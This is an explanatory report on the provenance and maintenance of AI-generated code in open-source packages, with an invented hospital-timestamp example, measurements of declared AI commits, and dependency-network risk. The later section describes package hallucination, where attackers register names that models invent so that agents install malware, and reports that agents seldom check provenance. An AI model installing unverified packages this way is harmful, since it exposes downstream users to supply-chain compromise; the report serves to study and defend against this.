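# Provenance and maintenance of AI-generated code in software ecosystems

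## What do provenance and maintenance burden mean in software?

In software, provenance is a record of where a program or part of one came from, including who or what wrote it, who approved it, and which steps turned it into what people install. Maintenance burden is the continuing work of keeping the program usable, which includes reviewing changes, fixing faults, updating the other software it relies on, and answering reports of problems. Both existed long before AI could write code, but they matter more now because AI systems write a growing share of the code in the shared packages that most software depends on. Some of those packages end up in critical systems, whose failure could cost lives or disrupt essential services.

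The word "provenance" comes from the art trade, and GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) keeps the comparison. Just as an art historian traces a painting from owner to owner, the user of a package should be able to trace it back to the exact source code and build steps behind it. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) uses a legal metaphor instead, a "chain of custody" for code. The *provenance* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is looser. It covers the chronology of a system's origin, development, ownership, location and changes, and treats the people and processes involved as optional. On that reading, a record can omit the author and still count as provenance. People can therefore easily mean different things by the word.

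### A change on its way to a hospital

In this invented example, Wardclock is a small open-source package that reads the timestamps in messages between hospital computers. On the autumn night when the clocks go back and the hour between one and two happens twice, it crashes on any message stamped 1:30. Ines, a programmer who uses Wardclock at work, asks a coding agent (an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human input) for a fix. The agent reads through the repository, which holds the project's files and their full history. It changes eleven lines, writes and runs a test, and saves the result as a commit, which is a single recorded change with an author, a date and a message.

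Nobody can alter that commit later without leaving a trace. In Git, the version-control program most projects use, each commit's identifier depends on its contents and on the commits before it, so rewriting an old commit changes every identifier that follows. The author field is much less reliable. Git copies the name from the settings on Ines's computer, and by default the commit carries only her name. Some agents add a disclosure trailer, a line at the end of the message such as Co-Authored-By or Assisted-by that names the AI tool, but Ines can delete it before anyone else sees it.

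She then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must accept or reject. A maintainer has the authority to accept changes to a project and release new versions. Wardclock's only maintainer is Tomas, who works on it in the evenings. Tomas reads the diff, which shows the lines that differ between the old and new versions, and asks why the change also modifies a function that handles missing time zones. Ines asks the agent and pastes its reply into the discussion. The reply sounds reasonable, and Tomas approves the change.

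The next step is the build, which turns source code into something people can install. A hosted build platform fetches the commit, runs the tests and bundles the files into a package, a published unit of reusable code. The platform also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which commit and steps produced the package. Tomas publishes the package on a registry, a service that distributes packages. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, a green check mark beside the version number on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, means that the publisher released the package with provenance.

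Nobody at the hospital has heard of Wardclock. A dependency is a package that other software uses, and Wardclock is a direct dependency of a popular message-reading package. A company that sells medication-scheduling software chose the message reader, which made Wardclock a transitive dependency of the company's software, one that nobody there picked. The company's next build automatically includes the new version of Wardclock. A month later, the hospital's technicians install the company's update on the server that calculates when each patient's next dose is due.

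### Four questions inside one word

The following autumn, a nurse notices that a dose is due an hour early. To find out where the faulty software came from, the hospital has to answer four questions, each with its own record.

Authorship provenance is the part of the record that shows who or what wrote the code. It consists of the commit metadata (the author field, the date, the message and any trailer), and it depends almost entirely on people being candid. For example, an earlier edition of the *AI Coding Assistants* guidance for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, asked contributors to add an Assisted-by line naming the tool and model version. In July 2026 Layton, a kernel developer, proposed deleting the rule, arguing that not everyone followed it and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. The maintainers decided in October to drop the requirement,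 as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. In the hospital's case, if Ines deleted her trailer, the commit looks like the work of a person.

To find out who reviewed the code, the hospital would look in the review log, where the site that hosts the repository keeps the discussion and the approval. The most developed rules for such records are in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that grades how trustworthy build and source records are. It long concentrated on builds, but version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a track for writing, reviewing and managing source code. At the top level of that track, SLSA's *Source* requirements call for two "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch, and define a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorized. Neither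 a coding agent nor Ines, an outsider, could be one of the two, so Wardclock, which has a single maintainer, could not reach that level. However, a project may let a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, merge changes without the two-person check. Whether a coding agent could qualify is less clear, since the definition requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code, and it limits the robot to explicitly defined contexts.

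Build provenance identifies the build that produced a package. A build attestation records this by tying the package to a commit and a set of build instructions. Build provenance exists because a package can differ from the source code it was supposedly built from, and someone who reads only the source would not notice.

To find out which components the product contains, the hospital needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes as a nested inventory, a list of ingredients. The hospital can learn from the vendor's SBOM that its server runs Wardclock, and which version, but little about how that version was made.

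The records are most useful in sequence. An investigator finds the version in the SBOM, uses the attestation to trace it to the commit, and then reads the review log and the metadata. If the vendor's SBOM lists only direct dependencies, it omits Wardclock, and the investigator won't know to read the other three records, however good they are.

Even an unbroken trail goes back only as far as the source, which SLSA defines as something that persons directly authored or reviewed. For the Wardclock fix, the trail therefore begins at the commit Tomas approved and leaves out Ines's request, the alternatives the agent tried and the test runs it discarded. Read literally, the definition also excludes code that an agent wrote and no person reviewed, and SLSA's model has no other obvious place for such code. This gap may be easy to fix, but it shows that the designers of these records assumed a person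 would write or review the code.

### The work that follows the writing

Tomas took on an obligation when he accepted the pull request. Maintenance burden consists of four kinds of work, and Wardclock required all four from him in the year after the release.

He reviews pull requests from other users, working out what each one does, whether it belongs in the project, and what it might break for people he has never met. He fixes faults, which usually begins with reproducing a problem that occurred on a machine he cannot see, from a description missing important details. He updates Wardclock's dependencies, a time-zone database and a testing tool, which change on their own schedules and sometimes break the package. He also handles vulnerability reports, in which someone claims that an attacker could exploit the package, and he has to take each one seriously until he has shown that it is wrong.

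AI has made it much easier to write code that maintainers must then review and maintain. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes the imbalance: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." The imbalance has partly historical causes. When contributors sent changes by mailing list, they had to subscribe, learn a project's customs and format a patch correctly. This effort filtered out people who did not care much, but it also shut out people who did, which is why many projects worked to lower the barrier. The pull request was the biggest step. Generated code removes most of the effort that remained. GitHub also points out that a contributor may get the credit for a change that the maintainer then has to look after.

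Code is written once but has to be maintained for as long as anyone uses it, so every accepted line adds to a maintenance burden that seldom shrinks. Reviewers also need much information that isn't in the diff. Tomas would have to know that some hospitals send timestamps without a time zone, and he couldn't learn that from the code, however fluent it was. Checking a report also takes about as much work whether its author spent a week on it or a minute. The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for security reports after AI-generated ones multiplied, each of which took hours to validate.

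The volume of reports has grown, but the problem is not wholly new. GitHub notes that Mozilla and GNOME, two long-standing open-source projects, built formal systems for sorting bug reports because most reports needed filtering, and that automated scanners were sending maintainers waves of reports well before generative AI.

A fair objection is that AI can also do maintenance. The Linux kernel's current *AI Coding Assistants* guidance states that an assistant able to find a bug can also fix it in all but very rare cases, and requires it to write the fix. The assistant must also try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, test its fix, and say what it could not do, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. Posch describes a kernel project that goes further by running several leading AI models on each patch so that one can catch what another has made up.

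Parts of review are getting easier, but someone still has to judge whether a change belongs in the project and take responsibility for it. The Linux kernel guidance leaves this to people. AI agents may not add the Signed-off-by line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it. As AI helps with more of the earlier work, more finished proposals reach the people who have to make these decisions.

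### What "audit" means

In this report, code is auditable if a person can establish what it does, why it is there and who is responsible for it. Elsewhere, a software audit can mean a search for security holes, a license check or a test of compliance with a regulation.

In the hospital's case, some of the three parts are easier to establish than others. A competent programmer can find out what the eleven lines do by reading and running them, with or without an AI's help. It is harder to establish why they are there. The commit message mentions a crash, but the only account of the change to the time-zone function is the paragraph that Ines pasted from the agent. She did not work out that reasoning herself, and the session that produced it may no longer exist. Ines submitted the change and Tomas accepted it, so there are two people who can be asked to answer for it.

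A person can answer for code without giving a legal name. SLSA accepts pseudonyms, since in open source an account's track record often matters more than a legal name. Fahad and colleagues, by contrast, would require every commit, whether written by a human or an AI, to carry a signature bound to a verified identity. They base trust on the identity of the coder or maintainer and leave automation unrestricted. Under such a rule, the hospital would know whom to call about the time-zone function, but the signature would not help that person explain the code.

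### Why a complete record is no proof of safety

Provenance records can be complete and accurate even when the code is wrong. Suppose that in the Wardclock case Ines left the trailer in, a second maintainer reviewed the change, the build platform signed its statement, and the SBOM listed every direct and indirect dependency. The code would still contain a mistake, because the agent stopped the crash by assuming that 1:30 always means the first 1:30 of the night. If a nurse gives a dose at the second 1:30, the system records it an hour too early and makes the next dose due an hour too early. The agent's test passes because it contains the same assumption.

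GitHub's *Artifact attestations* documentation warns that attestations "are not a guarantee that an artifact is secure" and leaves users to judge the content. SLSA lists code quality and intentionally malicious producers among the things it does not cover. Its example of such a producer's work is SpySheriff, a malicious product sold as protection against spyware. Even a flawless provenance record would have shown only that SpySheriff came from its makers.

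Provenance does rule out substitution. If the hospital runs a different version from the one Tomas reviewed, his review is no use to the hospital, and a build attestation lets someone detect the switch. GitHub points out that generating attestations brings no security benefit until somebody verifies them. Once somebody has, the hospital has good evidence that it is running the code Tomas reviewed, and can trust the installed package as much as his review justifies. If he only skimmed the eleven lines, the attestation doesn't justify any more trust than that.

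## How much of the code in widely used software is written by AI?

Nobody knows exactly. Figures published in 2026 range from under 1% to over 40%, mostly because people have counted different things in different collections of software. Among the packages that other software depends on most, about one commit in nineteen declared AI involvement in July 2026, according to the best count so far. The true share of commits made with AI help is almost certainly higher, and could be several times higher, because people can use AI without declaring it.

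The Wardclock fix shows how much the measured share of AI-written code depends on the unit counted. The fix was one commit of eleven lines in one pull request. It counts the same as a ten-thousand-line commit in a count of commits, but adds very little to a count of lines. A count of projects with any AI use would include all of Wardclock because of this fix, even if Tomas wrote everything else by hand. A survey would record Ines's estimate of the share of her code that the agent wrote. If she deleted the disclosure trailer, a count of declared commits would omit the fix.

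### The packages that other software depends on

The most relevant measurement is an August 2026 scan of the "critical set" on ecosyste.ms, an open index of packages. The set contains 8,605 packages, the most depended-on in sixteen registries. Because many packages share a repository, and some are hosted outside GitHub or have dead links, there were 5,682 repositories to scan. Leaving out merges, 3,533 of them received new commits during the twelve months to 29 July 2026.

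A commit counted if it carried any of four explicit signals:

- a known AI agent as its author or committer
- a known AI identity in a Co-Authored-By line
- an Assisted-By line naming an AI tool or model
- an attribution format peculiar to one tool

Ordinary mentions of AI in a commit message did not count. The names in Assisted-By lines needed checking because developers also use those lines to credit each other. For example, one raw match was a line crediting Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl.

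Over the year, 2.93% of commits (17,279 of 589,798) carried a signal of AI use. The monthly rate rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Most of that rise came early in 2026, when the rate passed 3% in February and 5% in March. It then stayed between 4.58% and 5.32%. Nearly all of the growth came from commits in which people declared that an AI tool had helped them, which rose from 0.08% to 4.92% of all commits. The share of commits with an autonomous agent as the author was 0.40% at the start of the year and 0.41% at the end, after a peak of 1.33%.

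Counting repositories instead of commits gives quite different results from the same data. In July 2026, 15.4% of the repositories with any commits had at least one that declared AI use, up from 2.4% the previous August. Over the whole year, the figure was 19.4% (687 of 3,533). About 6% of all scanned repositories contained a file of instructions for coding agents. Ten repositories account for 40.8% of the declared AI commits and a hundred account for 84.9%, while the median active repository had none. The yearly average of 2.93% is therefore a poor guide to any particular package.

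A single company can also change the rate for a whole registry. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, had the highest rate of the nine larger ecosystems at 6.84%, compared with 3.72% for npm, 2.57% for PyPI (the main registry for Python) and 1.60% for Maven (for Java). But Microsoft's repositories accounted for 95.6% of NuGet's declared commits, nearly all of them from an autonomous agent. Without those repositories, NuGet's rate falls to 0.88%, below Maven's.

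### Why a similar count came out under 1%

For *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, the software industry analyst firm RedMonk examined fifteen projects that many people rely on, choosing five small, five medium and five large ones by number of contributors. The firm favored projects written in C, an older language common in basic infrastructure, and acknowledged this bias. Of roughly 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026, under 1% had an AI agent as author or an AI tool as declared co-author, which RedMonk presents as a minimum estimate. Two projects accounted for 73% of these AI-attributed commits, and almost half of the fifteen had none.

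Over the same six months, the rate in the most-depended-on packages was 4.13%. The gap could come from the detector, since RedMonk looked for two signals and the larger scan for four, or from the choice of projects. Applying both detectors to both samples separates the two causes:

| Projects, January to June 2026 | Commits | Two signals | Four signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fifteen chosen by RedMonk | 17,323 | 0.54% | 1.05% |
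| Most-depended-on packages | 308,354 | 3.57% | 4.13% |

The two extra signals add about half a percentage point to the rate in either sample, while changing the sample adds about three points with either detector. The extra signals nearly double the rate for RedMonk's projects, but changing the sample multiplies the rate by about four using all four signals and by almost seven using RedMonk's rules. The choice of detector can matter more than the sample for a single repository. In go-git, a version of Git written in Go, 269 of 731 commits over the year carried one of the four signals, and RedMonk's rules would have caught 12.

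The gap is probably due to the kind of project in each sample. The most-depended-on packages include many that are smaller, newer and run by companies, and newer projects use coding agents much more. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for agent files in 128,018 GitHub projects and found them in 26% of the youngest tenth but 8% of the oldest. A sample of long-established C projects would therefore probably score low. RedMonk's figure is more informative about old infrastructure, which matters a good deal for critical systems, than about open source in general.

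### Where the larger figures come from

Robbes and colleagues estimated how many projects use agents at all, so their figure is much higher. They studied only active projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. On 21 February 2026 they put adoption at between 22.20% and 28.66%. The lower figure includes every project with a visible trace, meaning an agent's configuration or instruction file or a commit attributed to an agent. The higher figure adds an estimate of projects that use agents without leaving such a trace. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had attributed commits, so the researchers assumed that attributed commits also reveal 61% of the users among projects without agent files, and scaled up accordingly. They call this a very rough approximation.

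Adoption has kept rising. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same team, estimated 15% to 19% for October 2025, and an update to the main study gives 31.63% to 38.23% for the end of May 2026. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues give a range of 71.83% to 76.15% for projects created after August 2025. They warn that a project that reaches 100 commits within a few months may be unusually likely to have used an agent. All of these are percentages of projects, not of code, and a project can be counted because of a single instruction file.

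EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported that AI agents wrote the first drafts of 110 million GitHub pull requests in September 2026. That was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. The figure of over 40% comes from GitHub's own annual report on activity, *Octoverse* (2026). Some of these pull requests will never have become part of any program, and people may also have rewritten much of what the agents drafted.

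The figure also covers far more than shared packages. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as a share of all pull requests on the platform, which would include those in private repositories. Outside researchers can't access private repositories, and GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) put 81.5% of that year's contributions in them. *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (aiworld.eu, 2026) made a narrower count, using a list of critical open-source repositories from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The list defines "critical" very broadly, with a million repositories. The share of their pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

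Pull request counts and commit counts give very different pictures of which AI tools are used most. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' commits and compared the results with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests but only 843 commits, while Anthropic's Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The difference comes from how people use the tools. Codex usually submits its work as a pull request, and many projects squash a pull request into a single new commit when they accept it, which can erase the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly and includes its name in the commit.

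Khosravani and Mockus also report that the AI-attributed share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. This share isn't directly comparable to the 5.32% for the most-depended-on packages, because it covers only the 315,426 projects that had at least one AI-attributed commit. Including all other projects would lower it.

Another figure that sounds widely applicable is the 4% of public GitHub commits attributed to Claude Code alone. It comes from *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), an article published on 5 February by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The article credits the firm's own analysts and GitHub data, but does not explain alongside the figure how they identified the commits. The figure is plausible because the rate for all tools in the most-depended-on packages passed 3% that month. The article also predicted that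 Claude Code would account for more than 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026, which is a projection of a trend and should not be cited as a measurement.

Estimates of how much code inside companies is written by AI usually come from a survey by DX, a firm that measures developer productivity. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports that developers at more than 500 organizations estimated that AI wrote 27.4% of the code they merged in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier. Developers who use AI daily estimated 30.8%. These figures are self-reported, and developers can misjudge how AI affects their work. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. That study measured speed, not authorship,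 so it is more a reason for caution than evidence that 27.4% is too high.

The DX survey is also about amounts of code, and AI-assisted commits tend to be large. In the older projects Robbes and colleagues used for comparison, the median AI-assisted commit added 30 lines and the median human commit added 10. If every AI-assisted commit in the most-depended-on packages were three times as long as the others, 5.32% of commits would contain about 14% of the added lines. This is only an illustration, because medians are not averages, but it shows that a survey and a commit count could differ by a factor of nearly three for the same code.

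### From the declared share to the true share

The actual share of AI-assisted commits is the declared share divided by the disclosure rate, which is the proportion of AI-assisted commits that carry a marker. Take 10,000 commits from July 2026, of which 532 declare AI help. If developers declare 80% of their AI-assisted commits, the actual number is 665, or 6.65%. If they declare 20%, it is 2,660, or 26.6%. The scan's data are consistent with both figures.

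The trend is just as uncertain. The declared share grew elevenfold in a year, but RedMonk points out that such growth can reflect new labeling as well as new use. If the disclosure rate rose from 20% to 80% over the year, the true share rose from 2.4% to 6.65%, less than threefold. If the disclosure rate instead fell from 80% to 20%, the true share rose from 0.6% to 26.6%. There is some evidence against a general increase in disclosure. In the most-depended-on packages, Claude Code's co-author trailers rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, while Copilot's went from 1 to 2. Anthropic released two new models in February 2026, so growing use of Claude Code probably explains much of the increase.

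Three of the findings on the disclosure rate agree fairly well. In the study by Robbes and colleagues, 61% of the projects with agent files also had commits attributed to an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude commits in 63.6% of the projects with Claude configuration files. Among the most-depended-on packages, 228 of the 353 repositories with agent instructions (65%) had a declared commit. These are proportions of projects, so a project with one marked commit and five hundred unmarked ones counts as disclosing. There may also be errors in the other direction, because some of the silent projects may have set up an agent and never used it. Using a disclosure rate of 60-odd percent in the formula would therefore give an unreliable estimate of the true share, about 8 or 9%.

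The size of unmarked commits suggests that some AI-written code goes undetected. In new projects, Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit with no sign of AI added 29 lines, compared with 10 in older projects. They consider it implausible that people had become so much more productive, and conclude that many of these commits are undetected agent work. Agent work can easily go unmarked, since users can turn off Claude Code's signature in its settings. However, new projects also contain more code written from scratch, which tends to arrive in larger commits, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

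Pull request data also suggest that disclosure is incomplete. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found a visible agent marker on 17.8%, in data up to 1 December 2026. If GitHub's figure of over 40% applied to the same pull requests, fewer than half of those drafted by agents would carry a visible marker. But GitHub's figure appears to include private repositories, where companies may use agents more heavily. Amplifying's result could also depend on the time of day, since 1,990 public pull requests would probably arrive within a few minutes at September's volume.

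The gap between reported AI use and disclosure looks widest in quantum computing software. Li and colleagues examined eleven quantum projects and eight other scientific projects from January to September 2026. The median quantum project disclosed AI use in 0.57% of its commits and 0.43% of its pull requests, compared with 1.54% and 4.56% for the other projects. Yet in a survey of the quantum software community, 715 of the 917 respondents to the question said they used AI for quantum tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks included reading papers and learning concepts, and many respondents may never have contributed to the eleven projects. Individual habits also strongly affect disclosure rates. In one of the nineteen projects, half of the year's commits carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

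Asking contributors to disclose AI use may help, but nobody has shown by how much. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of AI policies in popular open-source projects require disclosure and 46.6% give no guidance on it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether such rules change what appears in commits and pull requests. In Li and colleagues' sample, all eight non-quantum projects ask for disclosure in their pull request forms, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do. That fits the higher rate in the non-quantum group, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

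The formula leaves out how much of each marked commit AI wrote. A marker records only that AI was involved, which can mean anything from one suggested line to the whole change. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that most developers in its data acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few credited them with writing code. RedMonk's argument that its count can only be too low is right for commits with any AI involvement, apart from a few false matches. As an estimate of the code AI wrote, a count of marked commits could be too high in places, because it attributes every line of a marked commit to AI even when a person wrote most of it.

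A method that examined the code itself would not depend on developers disclosing their use of AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish Python functions that people wrote in 2018 from AI-written versions of them. To produce those versions, one language model described each function in English and another wrote code from the description. Such a classifier may not work on code unlike its training examples. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran existing detectors on several well-known projects. In one of them, go-github, the detectors flagged 82% of the code as probably AI-generated in 2021, when few developers had access to a tool that could have written it, and 70% in 2025. For Kafka, a data-streaming system, the flagged share fell from 41% to 26% over the same years. AI use was growing throughout this period,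 so the detectors were evidently responding to something else, perhaps tidy and repetitive code.

The most direct test would match logs of what agents wrote with the commits that followed. Reock says DX plans to compare its survey with an automatic measure drawn from version control, which should at least show how inaccurate developers' impressions are at its client companies. For a package like Wardclock, any logs that were kept are on Ines's computer or with the company that runs the agent.

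## How far does a flaw in one package spread, and how does AI change the network?

Most packages have few or no others depending on them, so a flaw in one usually affects little else. But a small number each have a large part of their registry depending on them, and a flaw in one of those can reach more than a hundred thousand packages. AI writes some of the code in this network, and coding agents also decide which packages to install. They sometimes request packages that don't exist, and sometimes write a function themselves instead of installing a package. So far they seem to add few dependencies to established projects, but in tests they almost never checked where a package came from.

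### Reach and exposure

Researchers represent a registry as a directed graph, with a point for each package and an arrow from each package to those it depends on. A package's reach is everything that depends on it, directly or through other packages. A user's exposure is found by following the arrows the other way. It includes every package that an installation brings in, all of which the user has to trust, and every maintainer who can publish a new version of any of them.

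Wardclock and some invented software around it form a small dependency graph. Wardclock depends on a time-zone database, and the message reader depends on both Wardclock and a text parser. The company's medication scheduler uses the message reader. A lab-results viewer, which has nothing to do with timestamps, also uses the text parser. The graph omits Tomas's testing tool because installing Wardclock doesn't install it.

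| Software | Direct dependencies | Reach | Exposure (packages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-zone database | none | 3 | 0 |
| Text parser | none | 3 | 0 |
| Wardclock | time-zone database | 2 | 1 |
| Message reader | Wardclock, text parser | 1 | 3 |
| Medication scheduler | message reader | 0 | 4 |
| Lab-results viewer | text parser | 0 | 1 |

A flaw in the time-zone database can affect Wardclock, then the message reader, then the scheduler, so its reach is three. The scheduler has only one direct dependency, but flaws in four packages can affect it, so its exposure is four. The reach and exposure columns both add up to nine because they count the same pairs of packages, first by the package with the flaw and then by the package it can affect. Average reach and average exposure are therefore always equal, and the security question is how unevenly reach and exposure are distributed across packages.

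Suppose Dana publishes both the time-zone database and the text parser. Each package has a reach of three, but Dana's reach is four: Wardclock, the message reader, the scheduler and the viewer. The scheduler is exposed to four packages but only three maintainers, namely Dana, Tomas and whoever publishes the message reader.

### The npm network in 2018

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues defined these measures in *Small World with High Risks* (2019) and computed them for all of npm. They built a graph of 676,539 packages and 4.5 million dependencies from the registry's metadata on every release up to April 2018, then added the 199,327 accounts that could publish those packages. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011. Installing a package meant trusting an average of 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

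Reach was very uneven. About 24,500 packages, under 4% of the registry, reached ten or more others, while the top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086, or 20% to 25% of everything on npm. The study's average reach of about 230 is inconsistent with an average exposure of 79, because the two averages must be equal on the same graph. The researchers may have averaged over different sets of packages.

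Publishing rights were concentrated too. Each of 391 maintainers reached more than 10,000 packages, and 20 of them together reached over half of npm. Zimmermann and colleagues chose those 20 one at a time, each time adding the account that reached the most new packages. Finding the group with the greatest reach is computationally very hard, so a different 20 might reach even more. Because of this concentration, they estimated, vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

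A flaw's reach through the dependency network is an upper limit on the harm it can do. If the flaw is accidental, a dependent package is safe as long as it never calls the faulty function. Reach is much closer to the actual damage in a deliberate attack, because an npm package can run a script as soon as someone installs it, with that person's full permissions.

### What newer measurements add

Those figures are eight years old, and nobody seems to have published a newer measurement of maintainers' reach, but there are several newer figures for packages. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) sampled at random from the 3.9 million packages npm held in September 2023 and worked out the dependency networks of 1,077,946 of them. About 61% had dependencies, and 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere in their network. Half of the cases came from 23 vulnerabilities. Zimmermann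 and colleagues had found that up to 40% of packages relied on vulnerable code, but they tracked package names, whereas Robinson and colleagues tracked specific versions, so the lower figure is not evidence of improvement.

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated malicious updates in the npm network, weighted by downloads. An update to one of the 1,000 most influential packages affected 1.93% of downloads on average, or about 230 million a day at npm's 2024 volume of about 12 billion. They also tested pinning, a common defense in which a project accepts only one exact version of each direct dependency. In projects with roughly 500 or more packages, pinning slightly increased the risk from malicious updates, because npm then installs several versions of the same package and each brings its own dependencies. Coordinated pinning worked better. If 100 well-chosen packages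 pinned their dependencies, the average spread fell by 30%, and by 76% if npm also let them pass the pinned versions on to their users.

Exposure varies a lot between languages. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems and found an average of 80.3 for Maven but 10.2 for PyPI. The npm average of 83.7 is close to the 2018 average of 79 only by coincidence, because Arafat included tools that only a package's own developers install.

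AI systems have large dependency networks of their own. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together cover everything from collecting training data to running a finished model. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in 11,508 transitive packages. The dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. The real total is higher, because the researchers did not trace the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++. However, few products would use all 48 projects.

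### From a count to a risk

Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises any given package within a year, and suppose that packages are compromised independently of one another. The chance that none of an installation's n packages is compromised that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1%, an illustrative figure, the risk is 7.6% a year with 79 packages and 18% with 200. While n × p is small, the risk is close to n × p, so doubling the number of dependencies nearly doubles it. With 11,508 packages the formula gives more than 99.99%, which is a good reason to examine the independence assumption more closely.

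Packages with the same maintainer do not have independent risks. In the extreme case, one person publishes all 200 packages, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance per year of getting into that person's account. The yearly risk of at least one compromised package drops from 18% with independent packages to 0.1%, but a successful attacker gets all 200 at once. The expected number of compromised packages is 0.2 a year either way. Real installations fall in between. If accounts were the only way in, each with a 0.1% yearly risk, the 39 maintainers behind an average npm package in 2018 would put the yearly risk at 3.8% instead of 7.6%.

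When packages share maintainers, the formula overstates how often something goes wrong and badly understates how much can go wrong at once. A single hospital might prefer rarer, larger failures, but a national health service probably wouldn't, because every hospital running software that contains those packages would have problems on the same day.

Shared build tools have the same effect, and ordinary exposure counts leave many of them out. If one tool builds all n packages and an attacker compromises it with probability q, the risk becomes 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n, and one compromise of the tool can alter every package. To measure the reach of eslint-scope, a hijacked package that is part of a tool for checking JavaScript code, Zimmermann and colleagues had to widen their definition of reach to include development tools. The package then had a reach of over 100,000. In the AI projects that Cesarano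 and Monperrus mapped, the shared infrastructure for packaging, logging and monitoring contained 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code, and a compromise there could reach every other layer.

### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. An attacker can publish malware under such a name and wait for a developer or an agent to install it. Registration is free, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews a first upload.

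Spracklen and colleagues made the standard measurement of how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that the commercial models in that study invented 5.2% of the packages they named and the open ones 21.7%, for a total of 205,474 different invented names. Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and later checked the names against the live registries. The newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The leading open model had caught up with the commercial ones, but none of the five had a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo did in the earlier study.

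The five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models, although registry rules block some of the names. Only 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented appeared on a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no visible effect on registrations, but the sample was so small that only a very large effect would have shown up.

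These rates would miss a wrong name that an attacker had already registered, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A tool that only checks whether a package exists would accept them. Small models also invent far more names than larger ones. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named, and one about five times larger invented 21%.

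However, the figures may overstate the problem for coding agents. Churilov asked for each answer in one go, whereas an agent that tries to install an unregistered package name gets an error message and can correct itself. But the agent gets no error if somebody has already registered the name, which is when it needs the warning.

### The packages and versions that agents choose

Agents have rarely added dependencies to existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all in repositories with more than 100 stars. About 30% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. Those 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, largely because a few set up whole new projects. The new dependencies were mostly for testing and other development work.

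That is reassuring about established projects, but Twist and Zhang suggest that agents held back from adding dependencies partly because they had trouble installing packages, and newer agents may have less trouble. Even 1.3% could be a large number of pull requests. If that rate held for the 110 million that agents drafted on GitHub in September 2026, about 1.4 million would have added a dependency.

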